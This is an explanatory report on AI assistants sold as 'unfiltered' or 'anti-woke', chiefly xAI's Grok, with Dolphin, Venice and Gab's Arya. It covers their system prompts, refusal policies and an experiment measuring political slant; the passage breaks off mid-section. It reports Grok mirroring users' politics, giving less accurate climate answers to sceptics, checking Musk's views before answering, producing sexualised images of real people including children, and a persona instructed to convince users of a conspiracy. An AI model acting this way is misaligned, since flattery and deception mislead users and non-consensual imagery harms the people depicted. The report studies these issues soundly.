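# AI models marketed as unfiltered or anti-woke, and whether refusing little is a political commitment

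## What is being sold when a model is called unfiltered or anti-woke?

The best-known AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, refuse some requests and tend to answer political questions cautiously. A smaller group of products is marketed as an alternative to this caution. The best known is Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk advertises it as the alternative to "woke" AI. Others are Dolphin, a family of freely downloadable models trained to refuse very little; Venice, a service that offers one of those models as "Venice Uncensored"; and the assistant of Gab, a far-right social network. Words like "unfiltered", "uncensored" and "non-woke" cover several different qualities, but sellers use them as if they meant the same thing, so a buyer who wants one quality may get another.

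In February 2026, as xAI began testing Grok 4.20, Musk posted screenshots of four assistants being asked whether America is on stolen land. Gemini's answer, according to Fox News, was that the matter is "complex", while Grok's was "No". Musk called Grok "the only AI that doesn't equivocate" and the others "weak sauce".

Neither Gemini nor Grok refused. Gemini hedged and Grok took a side, so they differed in both their willingness to commit and the view they expressed. Directness alone does not set Grok apart, since ChatGPT's "short answer" in the same screenshots was "yes", which is as direct as "No". Musk was mostly advertising a different opinion. Grok's reply was also less blunt than his boast. Dagens' *Elon Musk boasts Grok denies US was built on stolen land* quotes its opening, that the country is "not simply 'on stolen land'". Grok then said the phrase oversimplifies a long history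 of treaties, wars and migration.

### How an assistant gets its manners

An assistant starts as a model that has learned to predict the next word in huge collections of text. In an example from Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), a model at this stage, given the question "What is the capital of France?", will probably continue with another question, such as "What is the capital of Germany?" It has already learned that the answer is Paris, but not that a question calls for a reply.

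Post-training, the stage after pretraining, teaches a model to respond to requests. Developers first show it requests paired with good replies. Surprisingly few pairs are enough, and Timoneda cites work that used around 13,000 and other work that used only 1,000. Then the model writes several answers to the same request, and people rank them. A second model learns to predict those rankings, and the developer adjusts the assistant until its answers score well.

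Models also learn to refuse through training. Eric Hartford, the programmer behind Dolphin, explains in his essay *Uncensored Models* that a model whose example replies include refusals learns when to refuse and how to word it. The NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026) describes large numbers of workers who teach models to do this. It lists xAI, which makes the most famous "unfiltered" assistant, among the companies that use the method, along with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

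The people who review a model's answers judge their politics as well as whether they are dangerous. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* describes a case in which Grok answered that Disney's diversity quota could help support "meaningful representation", and xAI employees flagged the answer as a violation of its principles. Staff at another company might well have accepted it.

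The company builds a product on top of the trained model. It writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything. It may also add a classifier that blocks certain requests before they reach the model, or a filter that changes an answer before the user sees it. Timoneda notes that developers disclose only part of this, so an outsider usually cannot tell which layer produced a given reply. The "No" in Musk's screenshot could have come from training on ranked examples, from a line in the system prompt, or from both.

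Sellers call a model "unfiltered" when it refuses little, for whatever reason. Taken literally, the word would mean only that the outermost layer is missing.

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked. Researchers define refusal differently, and every figure on the subject depends on the definition used. Timoneda also counts answers that take no position, so a reply that only called an issue "complex" would be a refusal by that measure but not in studies that count only an explicit "I can't help with that". A model's compliance rate is the share of requests it carries out.

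A developer's safety posture is its overall choice of what its model refuses, warns about, monitors or allows. Two companies whose models refuse equally often can have different postures if one watches for abuse and the other keeps no records. Minimal refusal is the posture of turning down as few requests as possible, usually only illegal ones.

Who decides how a model behaves depends on who holds it. The company decides for users of a proprietary model such as Grok. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the parameters, which are the numbers set during training. They can train the model further on examples they choose (the result is called a fine-tune) or remove its refusals, then run it on a private computer where the original developer cannot see how it is used. People who do this call the result an uncensored model.

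### What "woke" means to those who use it

"Woke" comes from African American English, where it meant alert to racial injustice. As a criticism, it now means that someone holds and preaches progressive views about race, gender and identity.

Musk mostly defines "anti-woke" by example. According to Newsmax's *Musk* (2026), screenshots he posted in one week showed Grok calling affirmative action "racist", misgendering Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender woman, and answering "yes" when asked whether "White Pride" was OK. He also shared a post praising Grok as the only chatbot to answer "No" on whether schools should teach critical race theory, an academic approach that treats racism as built into laws and institutions. He warned that the alternative to Grok was rule by an "insufferably woke and sanctimonious AI". By "sanctimonious" he is objecting to a chatbot's manner, while the screenshots concern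 the positions it takes. On another occasion he equated training AI to be woke with training it to lie, so he is also complaining about truthfulness.

There is evidence for the part of this claim about political slant, a consistent lean towards one side of contested questions. Timoneda cites a 2026 study in which 25 of 26 models landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a questionnaire that sorts people by their economic and social views. Timoneda also cites work in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. So the lean seems real, but its size depends a good deal on how it is measured.

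People who reject the word "woke" object that it condemns an answer before anyone has checked whether the answer is right. Landymore, in *Elon Musk Boasts That Grok Says America Isn't Built on Stolen Land*, treats the view Musk was mocking as plain history and accuses Grok of "blatantly lying". Each side accuses the other of falsehood, and calling an answer woke doesn't settle which side is right. The label also groups together disputes that need different treatment. Whether the United States broke treaties with Indigenous nations is a matter of record, but whether that makes today's country "stolen land" is a moral and legal judgement. How to refer to Caitlyn Jenner depends partly on courtesy and partly on beliefs about gender. An assistant could be accurate about the treaties and still show a political slant on the other two questions.

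### Four promises

Companies that market models as unfiltered or anti-woke promise some mix of fewer refusals, a different political slant, a ruder or more playful tone, and sexual content. They seldom separate these promises. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) offered answers to "spicy questions" that most other systems reject, and in the same few lines promised "a bit of wit" and a "rebellious streak". Further down, it said that AI tools should be useful to people "of all backgrounds and political views", an aim that fits poorly with Musk's later screenshots.

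A model can refuse less without taking on a political slant or a crude style. Cognitive Computations writes on the download page for *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B* that the model "does not impose its ethics or guidelines on you" and that "You decide the alignment", alignment being the values and limits that training builds in. Its example involves no politics or swearing. A system prompt makes Dolphin a coding assistant that writes only in the language Go, so a user who asks for Python should get Go instead. The "you" who decides is therefore the person who writes the system prompt, whose rule here overrides the user's request.

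A model can refuse often and still have a political slant. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants, in which otherwise identical users revealed different political views before asking their question. On abortion, Grok 4.3 mostly declined to take a position. When it did take one, it mirrored conservative users, moving its answer towards the views they had expressed, but gave liberals centrist answers. Someone who only counted refusals would have missed this and classed Grok as cautious.

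A model's tone is separate from its political views and from what it refuses to do. Writers in The Conversation described "perpetual satire and jest" as the essence of the early Grok, and Built In lists Grok personas ranging from loyal friend to unhinged comedian. A comedian persona could swear while answering a question about pizza toppings, hold no view on abortion, and still decline to explain how to build a bomb.

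Whether a model produces sexual content depends on which subjects its maker permits. Hartford defends erotic role-play as a legal use that mainstream models wrongly refuse. A company could build a service for that alone and keep it polite, silent on politics and strict about weapons. A model may also produce sexual content that its maker never advertised. Around the turn of 2026, as Masnick and Bode recount on Techdirt, users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children, without consent. The 2023 announcement had not offered such images. Musk at first joined the trend with a picture of himself, and later said that people who used Grok in that way would "suffer consequences".

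Venice's offer is close to Dolphin's because Dolphin's makers built its model. *What is Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition?*, the model's description as copied by the hosting company FriendliAI, gives their goal as "the most uncensored version" of an existing open-weight model from the French company Mistral. OpenRouter (2025), a marketplace for access to AI models, advertised a refusal rate of 2.2% for the Venice model, against 71% for Claude and 64% for GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Those are a seller's figures, and the announcement doesn't explain which requests produced them. For playfulness, Dolphin has a separate model for role-play and adventure stories, *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF*.

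Gab's founder, Andrew Torba, openly markets its AI model, Arya, as right-wing. In an email reproduced in *Gab AI*, a publication by the Blue Square Alliance Against Hate, which campaigns against antisemitism, he boasted that Arya was the only model "to consistently test on the right-wing quadrant". He also praised a "brief glimpse of an uncensored Grok", after Grok had produced antisemitic posts, and called that principle "a foundational feature" of Arya. He thus treats right-wing test results and the absence of censorship as a single selling point. The Daily Dot reported that Gab has also promised an AI that "reflects your Christian values". The worldview Torba wants to counter goes well beyond what Musk calls woke. The Antisemitism Research Center, another campaigning body, quotes him calling it "liberal/globalist/talmudic/satanic".

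The pitch depends on where the product is sold, however. On Apple's App Store, Gab AI offers GPT, Claude, Gemini and other models in one place, and its description mentions neither Christianity nor censorship.

The table goes by what the makers and their sales pages promise, whatever the products then do.

| Product | Fewer refusals | Political slant | Ruder or more playful tone | Sexual content |
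|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Yes: "spicy questions" | Yes in Musk's posts; the 2023 announcement aimed at all political views | Yes: "rebellious streak" | Not in the 2023 announcement |
| Dolphin | Yes: no imposed ethics | No: the owner decides | No: the owner sets it | Not on the model's page, though Hartford's essay defends it |
| Venice | Yes: 2.2% refusals advertised | No: control stays with the user | Only in the separate role-play model | Not named; the pitch is "creative freedom" |
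| Gab's Arya | Yes: "uncensored" | Yes: right-wing and Christian | Through the many personas that Gab offers beside it | Not in Torba's email or the App Store description |

### When a promise is a political commitment

A political commitment by an AI developer is a choice about contested values that the developer could have made differently. By this definition, training a model to answer either "No" or "complex" to a question about stolen land is a political commitment. Training it to answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France is not, because no values are in dispute.

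Timoneda argues that neutrality "is still an explicit position on how to handle political speech". By that argument, companies that are not openly partisan also take a position, including OpenAI, which instructs its models to have no political agenda, and Anthropic, which publishes a score for even-handedness. Refusing requests can also have political effects. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, by the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, reports a test in which ten commercial models were asked for flyers and poems criticising governments. The models refused 14% of the requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it. Whatever the cause, this gap leaves critics of repressive governments with less help.

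Some makers would accept the label. Hartford's group, Quixi AI, lists among its core values "Freedom" and "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations", a play on the American constitutional right to bear arms. Hartford argues in his essay that there is no "one true correct alignment" and that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve their own model. One reviewer of Gab's app praised Arya because it "has beliefs programmed in".

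Hartford's method shows how easily a maker can move from promising fewer refusals to promising less bias. He tried to remove both refusals and "biased answers" from the training examples. A reader replied under the essay that refusals are fairly easy to spot, but asked how anyone would identify bias, and whether Hartford would just be adding his own in another direction. The objection is a good one, because a program can search for "I cannot assist" but somebody has to decide what counts as biased.

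One question is whether such a product keeps its promise. Dagens, citing the technology site Futurism, reports that Grok gave a different answer when asked separately about stolen land, namely that much of the country came from Indigenous peoples through what many historians call theft, coercion or the violation of treaties. A customer who chose Grok for its earlier "No" could not rely on getting that answer.

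Whether this promise is neutral depends on whether Hartford is right to compare a model to a toaster, which should make toast when its owner wants it, without arguing. If the comparison holds, a maker who removes refusals has taken out a set of values without replacing them. If it doesn't, the maker has chosen whose wishes should prevail when a request could hurt someone else. That choice is a political commitment, even if the model has no opinion on abortion or stolen land.

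## What has xAI promised for Grok, and how does it try to deliver it?

Musk voiced the complaint behind Grok in December 2022, eleven months before xAI released it. Shortly after ChatGPT came out, a Twitter user asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether he could "turn off the woke settings for GPT". Musk responded that "the danger of training AI to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly", as Mollman recalled in *Elon Musk touts ‘real-time access to X’ as ‘massive advantage’* (2023). By equating wokeness with lying, Musk ruled out the possibility that an assistant could hold progressive views and tell the truth.

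### The promise from 2023 to 2026

In April 2023 Musk told Fox News that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to be politically correct and to say "untruthful things". According to Built In, he planned a rival called TruthGPT, a "maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe". He dropped the name, but when he launched xAI that July he described its purpose in similar terms, as understanding "the true nature of the universe". He has also promised "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not". Taken literally, that standard is even-handed, since an assistant that followed it would report a finding whichever side it embarrassed.

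xAI launched Grok in November 2023 with a lighthearted pitch. It modelled Grok on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's science-fiction comedy, intended it to "answer almost anything", and told people who hate humour not to use it. Musk called it "based", internet slang for stating unfashionable opinions without apology, and said that it "loves sarcasm". His example was a request for step-by-step instructions for making cocaine. Grok began with "Oh sure!", pretended to look up a recipe, and added that it was "totally going to help you with that". Grok was meant to answer almost anything, but the reply Musk used to advertise it opened by mocking the question, and the joke served as a refusal.

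Sarcasm is also hard to reconcile with a promise of truth, because a sarcastic reply means the opposite of its literal words. In the same announcement, xAI admitted that Grok could "generate false or contradictory information", so a reader who sees an odd claim has to work out whether it is a joke or a mistake.

Right-wing users, including the psychologist Jordan Peterson and the Republican politician Marjorie Taylor Greene, accused Grok of a liberal bent, according to Built In. Musk blamed the "woke content" it had absorbed from the internet. If a model's training text leans left, leaving the model alone will not make it neutral, so xAI's staff have to push its answers rightwards until they judge them neutral. By mid-2025 Musk was accusing Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promising an overhaul, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and on 4 July he announced that xAI had "improved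 @Grok significantly".

In early 2026 an xAI spokesperson made most of these promises in one sentence about Grok 4.20. The spokesperson called it "the only non-woke AI in existence", said it was "engineered to pursue maximum truth" and gave "unfiltered, evidence-based answers", and claimed that the "woke mind virus" had "lobotomized" every other major model. Attack of the Fanboy's *Elon Musk hails Grok 4.20 as the only ‘non-woke’ AI*, which relays a Fox News report, also describes two more comparisons like the one about stolen land. When asked for a yes or no on whether President Trump is racist, Grok answered "No", and the three rival assistants declined to give a one-word answer. When asked whether Trump was "right" to authorise a strike during the confrontation with Iran, Grok answered "yes", ChatGPT answered "no", and the other two said the matter was too complex.

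Whether Trump was right to order the strike is partly a moral question, like the one about stolen land, so being "evidence-based" cannot fully explain Grok's "yes". OpenAI made a similar claim when it told Fox that it designs ChatGPT to take an objective point of view and that, by its own measurements, detectable political bias appears in fewer than 0.01% of interactions. Grok and ChatGPT nevertheless gave opposite answers about the strike.

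The promises also conflict with each other. Suppose a user asks whether immigrants commit more crime than people born in the country, and the best statistics favour the progressive side. An assistant committed to truth should give the progressive answer, while a neutral one might describe both positions and let the user decide. If its makers have promised to resist progressive opinion, they have a motive to doubt the statistics, and if they have promised rebellious humour, the assistant may answer with a joke. Musk's screenshots come from questions where he thinks the promises agree, so nobody has to choose between them. The clearest conflict is between neutrality and opposition to wokeness. In 2023 xAI wanted Grok to be useful to people of all political views, but a company that calls some of those views a virus is no longer neutral about them.

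### What xAI writes into Grok's instructions

xAI's most visible tool is the system prompt. In May 2025, after what it called an unauthorised change had led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, the company began publishing its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* counted xAI and Anthropic as two of the only major AI companies to do this. In the first published version xAI told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical". One of xAI's co-founders had already given the reason for leaving prompts unprotected, which was that "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do".

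*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) reprints the full prompt for Grok 4, the model xAI released in July 2025. Most of the prompt covers practical matters such as subscription plans, image editing and when to use tables. xAI relies on the few lines about politics to deliver much of what it promised.

If a user tries to force "a certain format or partisan response" on a subjective political question, the rule lets Grok ignore the restriction and pursue "a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". A user who demands a yes or no on whether a politician is racist may therefore get a paragraph instead. Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT answered the question about Trump this way, and the spokesperson criticised them for it when promoting Grok 4.20. Grok was still free to comply, since the instruction says "may", and xAI could have changed the wording by 2026.

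For controversial questions that need a search, xAI's prompt asks Grok for sources that represent "all parties/stakeholders" and adds: "Assume subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased." This caution is sensible, but its scope is odd. Elsewhere in the prompt, xAI encourages deep searches of posts on X, the social network it owns, and calls X untrustworthy only when a user asks about Grok itself. Grok is therefore told to assume a newspaper columnist's opinion is biased, but the warning may not cover the same opinion posted on X, unless Grok counts X as media.

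In the best-known line of Grok's prompt, xAI tells it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided that good evidence supports them. PolitiFact, citing The Verge, dates this instruction and the one about media to the weekend of Musk's "improved" announcement. The evidence condition rules out claims that are merely offensive. But an instruction to state well-supported claims would have been enough, and by naming only the politically incorrect ones, xAI encourages Grok in one direction. A defender could answer, with Musk, that the training text pushes the other way and the line restores the balance. That defence depends on how far Grok would lean without the correction, which can't be determined from the prompt alone.

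xAI kept the line after Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks that same month. Kröger and Barkett's copy contains a further instruction, on questions about Grok's identity, which the company added in response to that episode, and the "politically incorrect" sentence stands a few lines below it.

### How much a few lines can change

To see whether outsiders could detect an ideological edit, Kröger and Barkett copied the prompt and wrote a second version with a conservative Christian slant. They asked Grok 4 the same five open questions under each version, including one on prayer in schools. A program turned every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged the lists for each version, and measured how similar the two averages were. It then shuffled the answers between the two batches many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference at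 least as large. The test flagged all 37 comparisons in which the prompt had changed and none of the 13 in which it had not.

This is good evidence that editing the prompt changes the answers. It is weaker evidence about politics, because the method detects any change in the answers, and earlier work found that even spelling mistakes in a prompt can cause a detectable one. The two researchers also tested only one edited version of Grok's prompt.

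Their edit changed xAI's request for "a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" to a request for a truth-seeking one that respects "traditional family values, limited government, and faith-based perspectives". They had to delete "non-partisan" but could keep "truth-seeking", because people with any worldview can ask for truth and usually expect it to agree with them.

In July 2025, xAI found that when users asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it searched for what Musk or the company had said on the topic so that its answer would match. xAI responded by instructing Grok to base its responses on its "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows these prompts closely, found the instruction in the published changes. But xAI's staff choose the training examples and write the prompt, so their choices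 still shape an "independent" answer that Grok reaches without consulting Musk's posts. The instruction is also missing from the Grok 4 prompt that Kröger and Barkett reprint, where xAI asks Grok to trust its "own knowledge and values" on questions about itself. xAI maintained more than one prompt, so no single prompt shows all of Grok's instructions.

xAI's publication of its prompts has had other gaps. When xAI explained the antisemitic posts, it blamed a prompt with the words "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison checked the history of the published prompts and did not find those words. He noted that xAI was updating its public copies by hand, and urged the company to automate the updates. In April 2026, Willison (2026) described Anthropic as the only major laboratory that publishes the prompts for its chat products. If he is right, one of the few ways for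 outsiders to check xAI's promise had lapsed, or had at least become too unreliable for him to count.

### What xAI tells its reviewers

Prompts are the part of xAI's method that the public can sometimes read. xAI also shapes Grok in post-training, where reviewers judge its answers. Built In, citing Business Insider, reports that the company told reviewers to challenge what Grok said about feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. The Disney answer that staff flagged as a violation was one result.

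An instruction of this kind has a more lasting effect than a line in a prompt. When reviewers consistently mark down one sort of answer, training makes the model give it less often, and the preference remains whatever prompt the company later adds. A business that builds its own product on Grok with its own prompt would inherit the preference too.

Built In does not report whether reviewers were also told to challenge Grok on ideas such as nationalism or free-market economics. If they were, the guidance would amount to a general demand for rigour. Otherwise it was one-sided, which fits Musk's theory that the raw model leans left and needs correcting, but also fits a plain wish for a right-leaning assistant. Reviewers would do the same work for either purpose, and the only difference would be where xAI told them to stop.

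### Personas, "Unhinged" and "Spicy"

Since 2023, xAI has turned Grok's rebellious streak into a set of optional personas. Each persona is a system prompt that gives the same underlying model a different character. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website had accidentally exposed the prompts for several of them, including a doctor, a therapist, a romantic anime character called Ani, and a conspiracy theorist whom xAI had instructed to convince users that "a secret global cabal" controls the world.

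The last of these is hard to reconcile with maximum truth, because the instruction was to convince people. xAI could reply that a user who picks a conspiracy theorist from a menu knows what to expect, as a theatre audience does, but an actor playing a crank does not usually try to convince the audience. xAI's own risk framework lists a tendency to deceive the user among the "concerning propensities" for which it tests its models.

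Sexual content, which xAI left out of its launch text, became a feature with the companions. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, describes "uncensored erotic roleplay", where "uncensored" has nothing to do with politics. The roleplay uses the techniques that mobile games use to keep players coming back. Users raise a relationship level and keep up daily streaks to unlock special clothing for the character, and the app sends notifications inviting them to continue a scene. The assessment also found that even companions made for teenagers could produce adult material after prolonged use.

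Grok has two modes whose names advertise their looseness, "Spicy" and "Unhinged". SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and filed to sell shares that May. In the filing, it warned investors that both modes bring heightened legal, regulatory and reputational risk, according to Particle News' *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok's Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk*. It had set aside roughly $530 million for probable losses in litigation, partly over sexualised images made without consent. Built In reports that plaintiffs in a class action allege xAI deliberately designed and marketed "Spicy Mode" and profited from it.

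### What Grok must still refuse

At launch, xAI named two limits. It would empower users "subject to the law", and it would develop safeguards against "catastrophic forms of malicious use". It has since turned these limits into a usage policy that binds users and a risk framework that covers what the model should decline.

xAI (2025) opened its usage policy of January 2025 with the aim to "maximize your control over how you use our Service". The company, now called SpaceXSI, kept that sentence in the version in force since 14 August 2026 (SpaceXSI, 2026). Users are free to do as they like as long as they use the service "to be a good human", obey the law and harm nobody. Some of the policy's many prohibitions restate criminal law, such as the bans on exploiting children and on hacking. Others go further than the law does in many places. For instance, users may not sexualise a real person's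 image, let Grok alone make decisions about someone's job or housing, or use it to help build a competing AI. Hateful speech and political propaganda have no entry of their own. Although Grok is sold as unfiltered, the policy also forbids "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into dropping its limits.

Users who break these rules can lose their accounts, whether or not Grok complied with the request. xAI has separate rules for what Grok should refuse, and it has reworded them more than once. The first version appeared in February 2025, in a draft of the company's risk framework (xAI, *RMF Draft*, 2025). xAI adopted a "basic refusal policy" that August (xAI, 2025), repeated it in December (xAI, 2025), and later changed the wording again (xAI, 2026).

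| Date | What Grok should decline |
|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Help with "highly injurious malicious use" |
| August 2025 | Requests that clearly show an intent to commit a crime that risks "severe harm to others" |
| December 2025 | The same |
| June 2026 | Requests showing clear intent to engage in "criminal or dual-use activity" |

Under the August 2025 rule, Grok is meant to refuse only when the user clearly intends to commit a crime that threatens severe harm to someone else. Grok could answer a question about shoplifting without getting caught, because the harm isn't severe enough. It could also tell users how much of a drug they can take, because the danger is to themselves. Someone who asks how a poison works without saying why hasn't shown clear intent. As written, the rule requires fewer refusals than a policy of declining whatever is illegal. The shoplifter could get an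 answer from Grok and still be in breach of the usage policy.

In June 2026 xAI removed the condition about severe harm and added "dual-use activity", which usually means work with both legitimate and harmful applications. That includes most computer-security research and much of chemistry. Read literally, the new rule would make Grok one of the strictest assistants on sale. It would have to refuse a security engineer who says she is testing her own company's network, because she has shown clear intent to do something dual-use. xAI probably did not mean this, since its framework describes the rule on cyberattacks more narrowly, as refusing requests "whose intentions are to perform cyber offense".

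But the same document also narrowed when some safeguards apply. In August 2025 Grok was to apply heightened safeguards to prompts that posed "a foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of large-scale violence. By June 2026 the section on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons reserved those safeguards for prompts that "demonstrate intent" to develop, use or spread such weapons. A test based on intent depends much more on what people reveal, so a careful person who hides the purpose of a question can more easily get past it than a test based on risk, although xAI says it is also improving its models' ability to identify malicious users.

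To enforce all this, xAI says it trains its models to recognise and decline harmful requests, writes its refusal policy into system prompts as "high-priority instructions", and runs classifiers on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The classifiers are filters, and xAI calls them that, so "unfiltered" was never literally true of the product this framework describes. The Grok 4 prompt from 2025 that Kröger and Barkett reprint has no instruction to refuse criminal requests, which suggests that refusals then came from training or from a separate prompt.

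In its 2026 framework, xAI states that its models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests even without any safety-specific training data". It attributes this to post-training in general, but does not explain whether the ordinary training examples contained refusals that the models copied. If the observation holds, teaching a model to be a helpful assistant also makes it somewhat reluctant to fulfill malicious requests, and a company that wants no such reluctance has to train it away.

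### What the company advertises now

The latest entry in SpaceXSI's list of announcements is SpaceXSI's *Grok Voice 3.0* (2026), dated 14 October. The newest language model listed is Grok 4.7, released on 21 September, which the company calls its "most powerful model for coding and knowledge work" and promotes for its speed and price. Other entries from the same year offer Grok inside Excel, Outlook and the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft. None of the one-line descriptions since the SpaceX takeover mentions wokeness, politics or the pursuit of truth, and Grok 4.20, the "only non-woke AI in existence", has no entry. Musk and the spokesperson made that pitch on X and in the press, so business customers see different advertising from Musk's followers.

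On 1 September the company promoted a result from LatchBio, an outside firm that had tested Grok on dangerous questions about biology. According to SpaceXSI's summary, Grok 4.6 was better than every other "frontier system" (the most advanced models on the market) at spotting and refusing dangerous queries. When xAI launched Grok in 2023, it had recommended the model for answering questions that other systems reject.

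## Where does Grok stand on political questions when it is tested?

Tests of Grok's politics have given different results depending on the version, year and method. Timoneda recounts that the researcher David Rozado found Grok leaned left in December 2023, a month after its launch, and that xAI promised to make it more neutral. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) mentions some later evaluations that group Grok with the left-leaning majority of models, and another in which it was the only right-leaning model of eight. The most detailed evidence comes from Timoneda's experiment in the summer of 2026, in which Grok 4.3 mostly declined to take a side on contested questions, but usually took the conservative side when it did take one.

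### An experiment with scripted users

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending out identical job applications under different names and comparing the replies. Timoneda's scripted conversations follow the same design and vary the user's political views at random. The six systems were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, xAI's Grok 4.3 and three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Timoneda registered the topics, scripts, scoring rules and main calculations on 2 July 2026, before collecting any data, which reduces the risk of picking the most striking analysis afterwards.

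Each conversation opened with seven short messages. On abortion, the user said they were deciding how to vote. A strongly conservative user then said life starts at conception and abortion should be completely illegal, while a strongly liberal one said the government has no business telling anyone what to do with their body. There were also moderates on both sides, undecided users, and a group who revealed nothing. The user then asked whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a straight answer without hinting which answer they wanted. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for every combination of system, topic and type of user.

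GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also served as judges. They read each answer without the conversation around it and first decided whether it took a position. They counted an answer as a refusal if the system declined, deflected, or described both sides without endorsing either. They counted it as a position if the system said in its own voice that both sides had real merit. The judges then placed each position on a scale from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

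| System | Abortion answers that took no position | Average position, lowest to highest by type of user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Mostly moderate |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None taken |

In its answers to strong conservatives, Grok had its lowest average, 0.07, which amounts to a total ban. Its answers to strong liberals averaged 4.05, still on the restrictive side of the midpoint.

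GPT-5.5 and Grok shifted their answers toward the user's politics by similar amounts, about three and a half points and four points, so they differ mainly in where they started. GPT-5.5 went from "legal in nearly all cases" for liberals to a compromise for conservatives, while Grok went from a somewhat restrictive compromise for liberals to a ban for conservatives. When Grok answered strong liberals, it therefore gave a more restrictive position than GPT-5.5 gave strong conservatives.

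Grok also showed a political lean before users asked the question. In an extra analysis outside the registered plan, the judges scored each system's replies while users were still describing their views. Most systems drifted towards the user's views. Only Grok argued back, and it did so with strong liberals, telling them that abortion needed restrictions. Its replies to their last statement scored 3.49 on average.

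### How an average can hide a lean

Many evaluations score a non-committal answer as 5, the middle of the scale. Suppose a model gives 100 answers about abortion. In 85 of them it takes no position and scores 5, and the other 15 average 2, which is close to a ban. The model's overall average is 4.55, inside the range from 4 to 6 that Timoneda had registered as neutral. A reader would take the model for a centrist, even though the positions it did take were, on average, well to one side.

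If the 15 answers averaged 8 instead, the overall average would be 5.45. Two models whose stated positions differ by six points would then appear less than one point apart. The same thing happens with Timoneda's real data. When Grok took a position, that position moved by 0.73 points for each step from conservative to liberal on a five-step scale of users' politics. Scoring the refusals at 5 lowers the figure to 0.15, which makes Grok seem hardly to respond to the user's politics.

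There is a reasonable case for scoring refusals at 5, because someone who reads a summary of both sides may well come away near the midpoint, and Grok gave most users in the experiment such a summary. An average meant to show what a typical user hears should include those answers. Averaging only the answers that take a position makes Grok sound like a campaigner against abortion, when it usually stays out of the argument. Reports should give both the share of refusals and the average of the remaining answers, since neither is much use alone.

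### Climate change and Nazism

Abortion is a dispute about values, so a developer can defend either answer or declining to answer. Timoneda also asked about human-caused climate change, where the evidence supports one answer. On this question, a score of 10 meant saying that warming is mainly human-caused and a serious threat. GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave sceptics practically the same answer as everyone else, and scores at the two extremes differed by less than 0.2 points. Gemma's answers agreed with the science when it gave them, but it gave sceptics no position about half the time.

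Grok always answered, but its answers on climate change varied with the user's views. Users who had revealed nothing got an average of 9.64, while strong sceptics got 6.78, roughly the view that warming is human-caused but overblown. In 22% of its answers to one group of sceptics and 31% to the other, Grok agreed outright that the warming was mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. This result is harder to defend than the one on abortion, because xAI markets Grok as truth-seeking, and Grok gave less accurate answers to people who already doubted the evidence.

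Mirroring may be only part of the explanation. Grok gave 8.35 to users who strongly accepted the science, also below the 9.64 it gave to users who had said nothing about themselves. Talking about the politics of climate change seems to have weakened its answers whatever the user's view, but pressing for a straight answer moved Grok towards the scientific consensus by 0.85 points each time.

Grok and the five other systems condemned Nazism to every user, including one who said that history judges the Nazis too harshly. Grok's scores were misleadingly low at first because it usually replied only "Yes" when asked for a straight answer on whether Nazism was evil. The judges saw just that word and often gave it a 5 or a 0. When Timoneda rescored 75 of Grok's answers in context, its average rose to 10.

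### Catalonia, guns and pizza

The second contested question was whether Catalonia should be independent from Spain. Grok took no position in 70% of its answers. When it did take one, it leaned towards Spanish unity, the view Spanish conservatives hold, for every type of user. It also refused more often the more a user favoured independence, by about 13 percentage points for each step on the scale. The scoring may slightly exaggerate the lean towards unity, because Timoneda's registered scale counted answers such as "only within the constitution" as favouring unity, although someone with no view on independence could give that answer out of respect for the law.

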